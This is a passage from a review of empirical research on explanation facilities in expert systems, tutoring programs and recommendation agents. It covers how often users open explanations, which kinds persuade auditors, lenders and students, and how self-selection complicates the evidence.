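Everett, a doctoral student at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, used a different task, matching products to production processes. A factory that makes a few custom machines, for example, needs a different layout from one that makes millions of identical bottles. The 260 participants, all students, used a simulated expert-system interface whose explanations varied in content and presentation. Some participants saw the explanations automatically, and others had to request them.

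Everett concluded only that the extra keystroke "may" affect whether people view explanations and, as a result, whether they think the system is adequate. This caution is appropriate because when an explanation appears automatically, there is no request to record, and users may not read it. To compare the two arrangements properly, a researcher has to know where people were looking.

Eye-trackers now make that possible. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) describes an experiment with a tutoring program that gives students hints and can explain them. In one group, students had to open the explanations themselves, and 7 of 16 (43.8%) did. For another group, the program displayed the first page of the explanation with the hint.

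The analysis of attention covered 14 students who had to ask for an explanation and 16 who received one automatically. Of the 14, 6 opened the first page, and they averaged 13.0 on the study's measure of attention to it. The 16 who received the page automatically averaged 12.0, so they looked at it about as much as the students who had asked for it. If the 8 students who never opened the page count as zero, the average for everyone who had to ask drops to about 5.6, less than half the average for the other group.

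Fourteen of the 16 students in the automatic group looked at some of the further pages, but only 3 of the 14 in the optional group did. Those 3 gave the pages much more attention on average. Automatic display seems to get more students to read further, though less closely than the few who do so when display is optional. With groups this small, a few unusual students could have produced the pattern.

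*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), an earlier study of a tutoring system that explained its hints, found more interest in explanations. Its 24 participants opened the explanation for three-quarters of the hints they received, on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 43.8%, which is a share of people rather than hints. Participants spent an average of 38.5 seconds per hint looking at explanations, with individual figures ranging from less than a second to 140 seconds. They generally cared more about why they had received a hint than how the program had produced it. They also opened a page less often the further down it was in the navigation. The effects of position and interest are hard to separate in such data because designers tend to put first what they expect people to want.

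An explanation's appearance can matter as much as its distance. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) gave people recommendations with explanations drawn from reviews, and let some of them click for more detail. Of those who could click, 48% used at least one option. The option labelled "what was reported" was used by 55.6% of users when the explanation was a table, 50% when it was a bar chart and 3.7% when it was a passage of text. The people who clicked were on average less familiar with data visualisations than those who did not, which fits Mao's finding that people ask when they have trouble understanding what they are shown.

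How often users read explanations thus depends heavily on design choices unrelated to whether the advice is right. A low request rate in one program doesn't show that its users didn't need explanations, and a well-placed link may account for much of a high rate.

### Systems in daily use

All of these figures come from people who knew they were in a study. Most were using the program for the first time, and their decisions would not cost anyone money. Logs from working expert systems would be better evidence, but very few seem to have been published, even though companies ran such systems on a large scale.

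The expert system ANALYST would have been an ideal place to collect them. *ANALYST* (Hutson, 1989) describes how the financing arm of General Motors installed the system in 230 branch offices, where 400 credit analysts used it to analyze the finances of car dealerships nearly 20,000 times a year. Their work closely resembled the task in Dhaliwal's and Mao's experiments. The developers had also extended the explanation facility that came with their programming tool to meet the analysts' needs.

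Laboratory results may not carry over to the workplace, and one possible reason is that analysts used the program regularly. Each did about 50 analyses a year. By the end of the first year, an analyst would have seen many of the same conclusions repeatedly and needed fewer definitions than a student who uses the program once. The company also expected to save 55,000 hours a year, or about two and three-quarter hours per analysis, and analysts who read every explanation would have saved less time.

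Gregor came closer to working conditions in a field experiment with 41 users of an operational system for personal financial planning, though the experiment did not record ordinary use.

For *Identification and evaluation of factors affecting use of knowledge-based systems* (1997), Hather worked with the engineering firm Lucas and tested 17 factors that might influence whether people use an expert system. Hather expected 9 of them, including the provision of explanations, to matter less, but providing explanations turned out to be among the factors with the greatest effect. This is evidence that having an explanation facility encourages people to use a system, but it doesn't show how often they open the explanations.

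*Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention* examined a year of server records from NHGDoc, a program that gave Dutch general practitioners and practice nurses alerts about their patients. Users opened the alerts in 0.35% of cases overall and in 0.24% of cases for patients with heart failure. The rate did not rise during the year.

These are rates for opening the advice itself. A doctor who never opens an alert won't go on to ask for the reasons behind it, so the rate for opening any explanation could only have been lower. Staff mostly ignored the alerts rather than turning them off, and fewer than 2% had switched off alerts on any topic.

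The same study shows why questionnaires cannot replace logs. Of the 111 general practitioners who answered a question about how often they used the program, 52% said never or rarely, 38% sometimes, and 10% often or always. A doctor who opens one alert a week and ignores hundreds could honestly answer "sometimes", but a reader who saw only the answers would think the program was in moderate use.

NHGDoc is an extreme case because it interrupted people who had not asked for advice, whereas someone who consults an expert system at least wants its conclusion. NHGDoc's log doesn't provide the missing rate of requests for explanations, but it gives reason to doubt that rates of 44% or 84% would hold in a busy workplace.

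### How firmly each cause is established

Researchers have tested some supposed causes of requests for explanations better than others. The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher controls the supposed cause, and the next best comes from consistent patterns in what people chose to do or said about their choices.

| What made people more likely to open an explanation | Main evidence | How firm |
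|---|---|---|
| Little effort to reach it | Mao and Everett varied it directly, and recent studies of tutoring and recommendation software agree | Firm, though the size of the effect varies greatly with the design |
| Advice already on the screen | Dhaliwal compared explanations before and after the advice | Fairly firm for FINALYZER |
| Trouble understanding the output | What Mao's participants said while they worked | Good evidence of a motive, but nobody varied the difficulty |
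| Doubt about whether the program was right | Dhaliwal's inverted U | Tentative, since reading may also have changed agreement |
| Time to spare | Two hurried experts in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* | Plausible and hardly tested |

Effort is the best-established reason users did not open explanations, and the easiest for a designer to change. Automatic display could show explanations to the confident users whom Dhaliwal found least likely to open them, and the 2024 tutoring experiment gives some evidence that people who never asked might look. But eye-tracking cannot show whether users who already agree with the advice would read the explanation critically.

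## Which kinds of explanation changed users' minds

People can read an explanation without changing their minds, so Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, measured how strongly auditors believed an expert system's conclusions before and after reading an explanation. Later experiments varied the length and tone of explanations, or tested whether explanations made people trust the adviser as a whole.

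### Twenty auditors and three kinds of explanation

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanations, describes a study in which Ye and Johnson had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that did part of an audit. The system gave six conclusions about a hypothetical medical products company. The auditors rated their belief in each conclusion, could choose to see a rule trace, a justification or a strategic explanation, and then rated their belief again.

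The table shows what the three kinds of explanation might look like for the conclusion that the company has set aside too little money for customers who will not pay. The example and its figures are invented.

| Kind | Explanation of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Rule trace | Bills more than 90 days overdue have risen from 8% to 15% of the total, but the reserve has stayed at 3%. A rule links this combination to a reserve that is too small. |
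| Justification | The longer a bill goes unpaid, the less likely the customer is to pay it, so a company with older bills needs a larger reserve. |
| Strategic explanation | The system first checks the accounts where a mistake would change the reported profit most. Unpaid bills are one of this company's largest assets, so it looked at them early. |

Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their beliefs most. The auditors also preferred rule traces and justifications to strategic explanations and spent more time on the first two. Ye and Johnson's abstract gives no figures for the changes in belief, so it doesn't show how persuasive the justifications were.

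Toulmin's model of argument, on which Ye and Johnson based the experiment, predicts this order. An auditor who doubts the conclusion about the reserve probably accepts the figures for overdue bills, which come from the company's own books. The auditor may still doubt the rule, and only the justification supports it. A strategic explanation gives the reason the system looked at the reserve early, which is no reason to think the reserve is too small.

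Still, it is odd that a justification would persuade experienced auditors, who already know that old bills often go unpaid. Perhaps it worked partly by reassuring them about the program. An auditor who recognizes the principle behind a rule learns that the rule has a sensible basis, and may then trust the program on points that are harder to check.

The design leaves other possibilities open. If the auditors chose which kind of explanation to read, they may have picked justifications for the conclusions they were most ready to accept. With twenty people and six conclusions, the study had at most 120 pairs of ratings, divided among three kinds of explanation. Belief can also rise just because someone has thought about a conclusion for longer. Comparison with a group that rated each conclusion twice without reading anything in between would have shown how much of the change came from the explanations.

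The main limitation is that the company, like FINALYZER's Canacom, was fictional, so nobody could check whether the auditors were right to change their minds. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where, as in auditing, decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive explanation of bad advice could do the most damage in those fields, because the mistake might go unnoticed for years.

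### Was there a second experiment?

Ye published another paper in 1995, *The value of explanation in expert systems for auditing*, a study of ten expert and ten novice auditors. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support*, list it as evidence that justifications persuade people better than rule traces or strategic explanations. Its subject, result and total of 20 auditors match Ye and Johnson's paper, which suggests both papers report the same experiment.

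However, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that all of Ye and Johnson's participants had more than six years of experience, which would be odd if ten of them were novices. If that is accurate, the two groups overlapped by ten people at most. Both groups could still have used the same simulated system and explanations, so it is safest not to count the two papers as independent support for justification.

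Everett's experiment with 260 students is more clearly independent. Most of the students' opinions of the system depended strongly on whether it offered justifications, and Everett concluded that acceptance of an expert system may depend on them. But students who had justifications also rated ease of use differently, although justifications do not make a program easier to operate. The justifications seem to have given students a good general impression of the system, which affected their answers to unrelated questions. Everett's results are therefore better evidence that people like justifications than that they weigh them carefully.

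Rule traces did better in an experiment by Tan, Tan and Teo (2012), which Nunes and Jannach also list, on a program that advised consumers on what to buy. They scored higher than justifications and strategic explanations on effectiveness (roughly, how well people judged the products) and on usefulness, while satisfaction did not differ. Ye and Johnson measured persuasion, so the two results are compatible, and they suggest that the most persuasive kind of explanation may not be the kind that helps people choose well. Shoppers may also have more use for a rule trace than auditors do, because they can compare it with what they told the program they wanted.

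Other recommendation systems persuaded people without justifying anything in Toulmin's sense. In the studies that Nunes and Jannach reviewed, the persuasive explanations were mainly social, such as other users' ratings of a product. Such ratings can be good evidence about a film, but they don't explain why it is good.

Whether an explanation is positive or negative can also matter. Swinney (1995) gave 41 professional auditors printed conclusions and explanations from an expert system that judged whether a reserve for bad loans was large enough. Swinney worried that a favourable evaluation would make auditors less sceptical. According to Nunes and Jannach, the system's negative explanations influenced the auditors more than its positive ones. Auditors have good reason to take warnings more seriously than reassurance, because overlooking a real problem can be much worse than investigating one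 that doesn't exist.

### Longer and more confident explanations

An explanation's style might also help persuade people. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) tested this in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*. They used a decision support system (DSS), a program that usually derives its advice from a mathematical model rather than from experts' rules. They expected long explanations to be more persuasive than short ones, and confident wording to be more persuasive than tentative wording.

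The participants were 116 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each received a booklet with 30 graphs of stock prices. Every graph came with a forecast of the next price, a range with a 95% chance of containing that price, and an explanation. In one example, the forecast was 3,630 Turkish lira and the range was 2,530 to 4,730. The students could keep or change the forecast, the range or both. The researchers took a change as a sign that the explanation had failed to persuade the student.

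Short explanations were up to a line and a half long, and long ones were four or five lines. Confident versions used words such as "definitely", and tentative ones used words such as "possibly". For example, a new government subsidy was "certainly responsible" for a price rise in one confident version, but "may have led to" it in the tentative version. Each student saw only one of the four combinations of length and confidence.

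| Explanation | Forecasts changed | Ranges changed | Average change in the width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and tentative | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Short and confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long and tentative | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Long and confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

Gönül and colleagues write in their abstract that strongly confident and long explanations were more effective at getting people to accept the ranges. Nunes and Jannach repeat this as a finding that such explanations are more persuasive. But in the body of the paper, Gönül and colleagues conclude that the results supported neither of their two predictions.

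The four groups did not differ significantly in how often students changed the forecasts themselves or by how much. For the ranges, length alone made no significant difference. Confident wording reduced the average change in width from about 16.4% to 14.8%, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048, where 0.05 is the usual limit) and came almost entirely from the long explanations. The combination of length and confidence affected both how often students changed the ranges and how much they changed the width. Students with long, confident explanations made the smallest changes in width, but those with short, tentative explanations changed the ranges least often. Students changed slightly more ranges when the wording was confident (about 56%, against 54%) and when the explanation was long (about 55%, against 54%), but neither difference was significant.

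Even these effects are doubtful. The statistical tests treated the 3,480 decisions as separate observations, although 116 people had made 30 decisions each. Some students probably changed almost all their decisions and others almost none, so a few such people in one group could produce a difference that looks reliable. The stated group sizes also don't match the results. The paper puts 28 students in the long, confident group, but the number of decisions in the results implies 30. This may be only a typing error, but if someone mixed up the group labels, the effects would mean something different.

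The content of the explanations seemed to matter more. One class of 47 students also rated how informative each explanation was. They changed 54.8% of the forecasts when they found the explanation misleading, compared with 26.9% when they found it helpful. Their final forecasts differed from the actual price by an average of 16.0% after helpful explanations and 26.6% after misleading ones. Gönül and colleagues concluded that designers should care about an explanation's information value rather than its length or confidence.

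But the ratings may reflect what students already thought of the forecast. A student who expects the price to rise has a reason both to change a forecast of a fall and to call its explanation misleading. This could also account for the link with accuracy. The forecasts came from a standard statistical method that suited this kind of data, so students who left them alone would tend to do well whatever they thought of the explanations.

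The stories that the students rated also contained no real information. The researchers had generated the prices by adding random noise to a simple trend, and presented them as real stock prices. No subsidy had caused the rise, and the statistical method that produced the forecast used no information about subsidies. Even so, the students rated the explanations as somewhat helpful on average.

Every student received explanations, so the experiment could not show whether receiving an explanation made people accept more advice. Gönül and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lawrence and others that tested this. It compared technical explanations, which described the forecasting method and the reasons for using it, with managerial explanations, which described what the forecast meant for the data. Both kinds increased acceptance and raised people's confidence. Technical explanations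 resemble rule traces and managerial explanations resemble justifications, so the advantage of justification may be smaller in forecasting than in auditing.

### Trust in the adviser

People can trust a source without accepting a particular recommendation from it, or the reverse. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, studied initial trust in the source. They built an online recommendation agent, a program that asks shoppers about their needs and suggests products, and tested in the laboratory how its explanations affected that trust.

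Wang and Benbasat divided trust into three beliefs, defined in their earlier paper *Trust and TAM for Online Recommendation Agents* (2004). Competence is the belief that the agent has the skill and expertise to do its job. Benevolence is the belief that it cares about the user and acts in the user's interest. Integrity is the belief that it keeps to acceptable principles, such as honesty. The examples in the table are invented.

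| Explanation | What it might say about a camera | Beliefs it raised |
|---|---|---|
| How | You want to photograph children playing, so the agent looked for cameras that focus quickly | Competence and benevolence |
| Why | The agent asks how large your prints will be because large prints need more detail | Benevolence |
| Trade-off | A longer zoom would make the camera heavier and more expensive | Integrity |

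The pattern makes sense because a How explanation shows that the agent has a method and has used the shopper's own answers, and a trade-off explanation includes drawbacks that an honest salesperson would mention. Wang's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, reports the same pattern but uses the term "guidance" where the article has "trade-off explanations". The thesis and the article probably describe the same experiment.

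"Why" explanations did not raise users' belief in the agent's competence. This doesn't conflict with the success of justification among auditors, because the "why" explanations, like MYCIN's WHY command, mainly gave the purpose of the agent's questions.

The 2004 paper shows why a company would care about these beliefs. In that experiment, 120 students who did not own a digital camera used an agent to choose one for a friend and another for a relative. Different versions of the agent offered different levels of explanation. Students who trusted the agent more were more willing to adopt it, partly because they found it more useful. The students rated its benevolence at 6.2 on average and its competence at 5.6, on a scale from 1 to 9.

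A program does not care about its users, though the company behind it may or may not act in their interest. The students were rating a simulated agent built for research. An agent designed to steer people towards the most profitable products could give much the same explanations, and admitting that a longer zoom costs more would make it look honest too. Neither experiment tested whether explanations help people tell a trustworthy agent from an untrustworthy one.

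Explanations can lower trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason the agent did one thing rather than another, led to higher trust than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them. The paper also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, perhaps because the explanations repeated what people already knew.

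### Reassurance and reasons

Users can also welcome explanations without accepting more advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who used a prototype that gave advice on nurses' shifts generally welcomed its explanations, and four linked them to more trust and more willingness to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions people accepted, how confident they were in their decisions or how they scored the system on a trust questionnaire.

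Eye tracking in that study, however, showed that when the prototype gave explanations, people spent more time looking at them and less time looking at the shift plan. Users would have had to examine the plan to tell whether a suggestion was good. The researchers concluded that people treated the explanation as reassurance and did not evaluate it as evidence.

Explanations had little effect in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) either. Participants received an explanation of an AI system's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. Average confidence in their decisions ranged from 5.70 to 5.78 out of 7 across the three groups, and how much they said they relied on the system did not differ significantly. Participants were more confident when the system's certainty was high. Stated certainty may persuade people more than the reasons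 behind it, but the cases where the system was uncertain may also have been harder for people.

Justification has the strongest evidence of any kind of explanation for changing users' minds, but that evidence comes mainly from a small number of auditors and from students' opinions of a simulated system. The evidence for long texts and confident wording is much weaker. A relevant reason seems to persuade people better than an impressive style, which is encouraging, but the students in the stock-price study found reasons helpful even though the researchers had made them up.

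An experiment has to compare how much explanations move people towards right and wrong advice to show that people are responding to the quality of a reason. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) made this comparison by letting people choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. With text explanations, participants with no AI experience switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right.

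## How experts and novices differed

Experts should be better than novices at telling a sound explanation from a poor one, so how well explanations protect people from bad advice depends partly on who finds them persuasive. Three studies compared more and less skilled users of expert systems, in insolvency, commercial lending and computer repair, and their results only partly agree.

### Insolvency professionals and a working system

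*A validated expert system for decision making in corporate recovery* (Collier, Leech and Clark, 1999) described INSOLVE, an expert system for insolvency practitioners, who must judge whether a company that cannot pay its debts should keep trading or close. The researchers validated it with 17 experts. Some of them later built a full explanation facility into a working system for complex decisions, and senior professionals who tried it judged it very favourably (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2004, *Explanation provision and use in an intelligent decision aid*).

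In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006), Arnold, Herbert and colleagues had 146 insolvency professionals use a fully functioning expert system for a complex judgment. The 64 experts were partners and managers in their firms, and the 82 novices were lower-ranking insolvency professionals.

The system offered feedforward explanations while users entered information about the company, and feedback explanations after it made its recommendation. It also offered definitions. The table shows which group used each kind more and gives invented examples for a struggling furniture shop.

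| Kind of explanation | Example | Who used it more |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A secured creditor has a legal claim on particular property if the company fails to pay | Novices |
| Feedforward | The more of the stock a bank has a claim on, the less money there is to keep the shop running | Novices |
| Feedback | The shop should close because its expected sales will not cover rent and wages | Experts |

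Novices also used more explanations about how to start on the problem, while experts used more about procedure. In *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (2018), Arnold, Collier and colleagues relate this pattern to Anderson's theory of skill, in which people learn facts before they combine them into procedures. On this view, the novices were still learning how to do the task, and the experts, who already knew how, wanted to know why the system suggested a course of action and what information it had used.

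Dhaliwal and Mao had also found that experts and novices preferred different types of explanation, though their categories don't match these closely enough for a direct comparison.

The novices read more of the explanations that could help them form their own opinion, but less of the material that would have let them check the recommendation.

Users were more likely to follow the recommendation when the system had an explanation facility. Experts were also more likely to follow it the more feedback explanations they used. Arnold and colleagues concluded that the explanations had led the experts to agree.

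The first result is stronger evidence of persuasion, because users could not choose whether their version of the system had explanations, whereas the experts chose how many to read. An expert who rejected the recommendation might have read nothing and then ignored the advice, while one who was inclined to accept it might have read several explanations to be sure. This would produce the same pattern even if no explanation had changed anyone's mind. Dhaliwal's finding that people who strongly disagreed with a program opened few explanations makes this a real possibility.

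### Lenders and students

Nah and Benbasat compared experts and novices on the loan application from Canacom, FINALYZER's fictional company. The 18 experts regularly made commercial loan decisions at two large financial institutions and had worked in financial analysis for an average of 13.3 years. The 27 novices were business students who had studied a good deal of accounting but had never practised financial analysis. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 7 (bad), the experts rated themselves 1.9 as analysts and the novices 3.8.

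Participants rated the company individually, then agreed on ratings in groups of three with FINALYZER's help, and then rated it individually again. There were nine groups of novices and six of experts. The first two rows of the table use the total distance from the source experts' ratings.

| Measure | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Group's final distance from the source experts | 4.9 | 6.8 |
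| Group's movement toward the source experts | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Distance between members' final private ratings and the group's | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Usefulness of the program, from 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The novices ended closer to the source experts and moved more than twice as far toward them. Adding the movement to the final distance gives an average starting distance of about 9.2 points for the novices and 8.5 for the experts, so the novices closed almost half the gap and the experts about a fifth. The figures for the experts are approximate because one expert left an early rating blank and Nah and Benbasat could calculate movement for only five of the six groups. At least one of those five groups moved away from the source experts, by one point.

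Experts also resisted their group's views more than novices did. After agreeing on group ratings, experts gave private ratings that differed from the group's by a total of 9.7 points per group, about twice the total for novices. With three members giving six ratings each, the average difference was roughly half a point per rating. Before the discussion, members of expert groups had been no further apart than members of novice groups. The expert groups' agreed ratings may therefore overstate how much their members had changed their minds.

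The experts' opinions of the program varied more than the novices'. Experts' ratings of its usefulness ranged from 1.9 to 6.1, while no novice rated it below 4.3.

### How much fifteen groups can show

The difference in final distance is less certain than the averages suggest. If every novice group is paired with every expert group, the novice group was closer to the source experts in about 77% of the 54 pairs, counting a tie as half. Nah and Benbasat report a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, but they used a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

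The one-tailed tests are defensible because Nah and Benbasat had predicted the direction of the effect from theory and from earlier studies of people working alone. But the result could have disappeared if one or two expert groups had happened to include more open-minded members.

Some of the movement may also have come from discussion, which can't be ruled out because every group used the program. Nah and Benbasat cite an earlier experiment in which novice groups outperformed individuals, with or without an expert system, and novice groups with a system outperformed those without one, so the program probably accounts for part of the novices' movement. There was no such comparison for experts, whose smaller movement could mean that the program influenced them less, that they learned less from each other, or both.

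Every group had both the program's analyses and its explanations, so it is hard to tell what persuaded the novices. However, in an earlier working paper, Nah and Benbasat attributed most of the shift in groups' judgments to the explanations.

### Careful scrutiny or defence of one's own view

Nah and Benbasat used two theories of persuasion to explain why the experts changed their views less. According to the first, the Elaboration Likelihood Model of the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, people can respond to a message by thinking through its arguments (the central route) or by relying on a cue such as the speaker's reputation (the peripheral route). Experts have the knowledge to take the central route. Novices may take either, and FINALYZER gave them a strong cue, since users in Dhaliwal's experiment had rated its expertise very highly.

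The second theory, Social Judgment-involvement Theory, concerns people's attachment to their opinions. An analyst whose career depends on judging companies well may find disagreement threatening and use expert knowledge to protect an opinion instead of testing it. Nah and Benbasat combined the two theories and suggested that experts examine advice closely but with bias.

It can be hard to tell whether an expert who disputes a program's conclusion is scrutinising it carefully or defending their own opinion. The professional who disputed FINALYZER's conclusion about asset turnover had a reasonable objection and admitted that the program might be right. But people defending an opinion also look for reasonable objections, and experts are good at finding them.

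The other results also fit both readings, since each predicts that experts will change their opinions less, disagree more with colleagues and find the program less useful. Nah and Benbasat inferred participants' attachment to their opinions from the high value that the financial industry places on analysts' skills, but did not measure it.

An experiment could tell the readings apart if the researchers knew who was right at the start:

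| Expert's first opinion | Program's advice | If experts scrutinize advice | If experts defend their opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | They keep their opinion | They keep their opinion |
| Wrong | Right | They change their opinion | They keep their opinion |

Only the second case distinguishes them. Because Canacom had no true ratings, nobody can say which case applies to an expert who disagreed with FINALYZER.

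There is also a simpler explanation that needs neither theory. People with good information of their own should give less weight to anyone else's. Suppose a user's rating is typically wrong by *u* points and the program's by *s* points, that the two errors are unrelated, and that neither rating tends to be too high or too low. The most accurate average of the two gives the program this weight:

*w* = *u*² / (*u*² + *s*²)

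If the program is typically wrong by 1 point, a novice who is typically wrong by 2 should give it a weight of 80%, while an expert who is typically wrong by only 1 should give it 50%. The expert adjusts their estimate less, though both are responding sensibly.

One result counts against this explanation. Before they saw the program, the experts' ratings were no closer to the source experts' than the novices' were (p = 0.53). Nah and Benbasat took this as a sign that the novices knew the subject, and used it to rule out the possibility that the experts changed their ratings less because they had started from more extreme positions. But if closeness to the source experts is a sound measure of judgment, as the study assumed, the experts had no more reason than the novices to stick to their opinions, and their high ratings of themselves suggest overconfidence.

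Alternatively, the standard may be poor. If experienced lenders with full information disagree with six other experienced analysts as much as students do, there may be no single right rating for a company like Canacom. The experts' resistance would then be reasonable, but the novices' movement toward the source experts would not be clear evidence of improvement. With so few participants, the test could also have missed a real difference between experts and novices at the start.

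Nah and Benbasat treated the experts' resistance as a problem to solve. They suggested giving experts deep explanations, which might weaken mistaken links between their general beliefs, and showing them how decisions had turned out. Showing outcomes seems better, because it would help experts learn when they should trust the program. A more persuasive explanation could just make them less critical. Nah and Benbasat left open whether attempts to change experts' attitudes would backfire.

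### Skill and the form of the advice

Lamberti and Wallace (1990), in *Intelligent Interface Design*, studied employees at work. *Intelligent-systems design*, a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute thesis that appears to report the same research, describes them as staff at a multinational computer manufacturer who used an expert system to diagnose computer faults.

The study compared high-skill and low-skill employees on problems with different levels of uncertainty. The expert system presented its knowledge either declaratively, as facts, or procedurally, as steps to follow. In an invented example about a disk drive that has stopped responding, the declarative version would be "A drive that spins but does not respond often has a faulty cable". The procedural version would be "Check whether the drive spins. If it does, replace the cable and test it again."

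The questions employees had to answer also varied. Some required them to organize their knowledge around concrete things, such as particular parts, and others around more abstract categories, such as types of fault.

High-skill employees solved the problems faster and more accurately, but the expert system improved the performance of low-skill employees more. Low-skill employees answered the concrete questions faster than high-skill employees, who did better on the abstract ones. Lamberti and Wallace concluded that knowledge should be presented differently to people at different skill levels, to match how they think about the problem. The published summaries of the study give the direction of these differences but not their size.

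A larger improvement doesn't necessarily mean that someone relied more on the advice. An employee who needs 40 minutes to find a fault can save 20, but one who needs only 15 cannot. In the lending experiment, experts and novices began about equally far from the source experts, so both could move about as far toward them. The high-skill employees already performed better at the start and had less to gain, so their smaller improvement is weaker evidence of how receptive they were.

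The study also asked about confidence in the system's recommendations and lines of reasoning, and high-skill employees gave higher ratings. If these ratings do refer to the system, the more skilled users trusted it more, whereas the expert lenders found FINALYZER less useful than the students did. Perhaps skilled staff could see that the system's reasoning about faults was sound. That is easier to check than a judgment about the quality of a company's management, because a repaired computer either works or doesn't.

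The thesis also reports a negative correlation between users' confidence and their problem-solving performance, which seems to conflict with the finding that high-skill employees were both more confident and more accurate. Both could be true if more confident people did worse within each skill level, or if "performance" here means the time taken, in which case confident users were faster. The correlation is therefore not good evidence that confident users were wrong more often.

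### Whether explanations persuaded the right people

In the lending experiment, explanations changed novices' minds more than professionals', although the professionals were better able to judge them. A novice who can't spot a mistake in FINALYZER's account of asset turnover may accept it, while a professional who could confirm that the account was right may not be willing to learn from it. If this holds generally, it is a serious problem, because explanations most influence the people who are least likely to catch their mistakes.

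Two other findings from the insolvency research suggest that this difficulty is real for novices. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision-makers' judgments*, found that such aids increased bias in novices' decisions but reduced it in experts'. The University of Melbourne's *Insolvency & Intelligent Systems Research*, which summarizes two decades of this work, concludes that the evidence does not support the expectation that novices with an intelligent system can perform like experts. Both findings concern the whole system, so they cannot show how much its explanations contributed.

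The finding about experts is less certain. It rests mainly on six groups of lenders, and it conflicts with the larger insolvency experiment, in which experts who read more feedback explanations followed the advice more. The experienced auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment also became more willing to accept a system's conclusions after reading explanations. Experts may be harder to persuade than novices, but explanations clearly can persuade them.

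The three studies also defined experts by job, training or experience, and none tested whether those experts could tell good explanations from bad ones. A lender with 13 years' experience would probably do this better than a student, but the lenders' first ratings of Canacom are a reason to check. A direct test would give both groups some explanations with deliberate mistakes and count how many mistakes each group caught.

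## Whether explanations improved decisions and learning

Persuasive explanations are useful only if they help people make better decisions. Some researchers therefore measured how well people solved problems when an expert system offered them explanations. Others measured what users could still do after the system was taken away. How much these studies can show depends on whether the researchers or the users themselves decided who would read explanations.

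### Forty-one users of a financial planner

*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (Gregor, 2001) reports the results of the field experiment on financial planning. Gregor was interested in cooperative problem solving, in which the person and the program each contribute part of the method. In an invented example, the program calculates how much a couple must save to retire at 60, and the couple work out how to fit the savings around a mortgage.

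As the effort theory predicts, users opened more explanations when a problem required them to cooperate with the program. The effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more fully in an earlier, guided stage. People who opened more explanations also solved the problems better, and there was some evidence that this link was stronger when cooperation was required.

Gregor controlled whether a problem called for cooperation, but each user decided how many explanations to open. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cooperation makes people open explanations than that opening them helps people.

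### How useless explanations can look useful

As in Dhaliwal's experiment, careful people may both open more explanations and do better anyway. Researchers call this self-selection. An invented case with 100 users shows how misleading it can be:

| | People | Share who open explanations | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 50 | 80% | 80% |
| Hurried users | 50 | 20% | 40% |

In this example, explanations have no effect on anyone. The 50 people who open them include 40 careful users and 10 hurried ones, and they solve 72% of their problems. The 50 who don't include 10 careful users and 40 hurried ones, and they solve 48%. A researcher who compared the two groups would credit the explanations with a gain of 24 percentage points.

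Self-selection can also hide a real benefit. Mao's participants read explanations mostly when they were confused. If such readers still do worse than people who understood from the start, explanations can look useless or harmful even when they helped.

Gregor's finding about the guided stage is a correlation, so it can't show which of two accounts is right. Some people may habitually look things up more than others or, more favourably, people who explored the explanations early may have learned what they were good for.

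Random assignment prevents this error. If a researcher had divided the 100 users by tossing a coin, each group would have had about 25 careful and 25 hurried people. Both groups would have solved about 60% of their problems, correctly showing that the explanations didn't help.

Most experiments give some users access to explanations and let them decide whether to read them. They therefore measure the effect of offering explanations, which can be much smaller than the effect of reading them. If 40% of people open the explanations they are offered, and reading adds 10 percentage points to the share of problems they solve, the whole group gains only 4 points on average.

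### Diagnosing problems during surgery

In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper (1993) randomly assigned access to explanations from ALARM, a program that interprets readings from patient monitors during surgery. ALARM calculated how likely various emergencies were using a Bayesian belief network, which links causes and symptoms by probabilities, rather than if-then rules like MYCIN's.

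A second program, INSITE, explained these results. It could show which readings supported a conclusion, which conflicted with it, which mattered most, and how each affected the conclusion through the network. These explanations resembled rule traces because INSITE produced them by analysing the network itself.

Six residents (doctors in specialist training) in anaesthesia and seven medical students each judged ten short cases. They first listed possible diagnoses and chose their next action without help, then consulted ALARM and answered the same questions again. Each person could use INSITE for half of the cases, so differences in how careful the participants were did not favour the cases with or without explanations. The researchers also matched the cases by difficulty before dividing them.

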